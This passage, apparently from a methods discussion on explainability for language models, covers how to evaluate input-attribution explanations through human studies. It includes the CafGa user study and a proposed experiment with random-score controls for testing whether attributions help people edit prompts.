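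Zhang and colleagues describe human evaluation as a gold standard in many cases, though they acknowledge that it can be biased and is hard to do on a large scale. The task given to participants matters a great deal. In the user study for *CafGa* (2025), a tool for customizing input attributions for language models, participants new to such explanations created them for five types of task, then rated the tool's usability and usefulness. Experts later compared these explanations with automatically generated ones and chose the most helpful. Such judgments of plausibility can show which explanations people find clear and convincing, but not whether the explanations help anyone do a task better.

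To measure whether attribution scores help people choose better changes to a prompt, researchers could show them stiff letters written by a model and ask which change to the prompt would make each one friendlier. The researchers would then make those changes and generate new letters to check. Some participants would see the prompt with its attribution scores, some the prompt alone, and some the prompt with random scores. The random scores are needed because highlighting alone might make people read the prompt more carefully.
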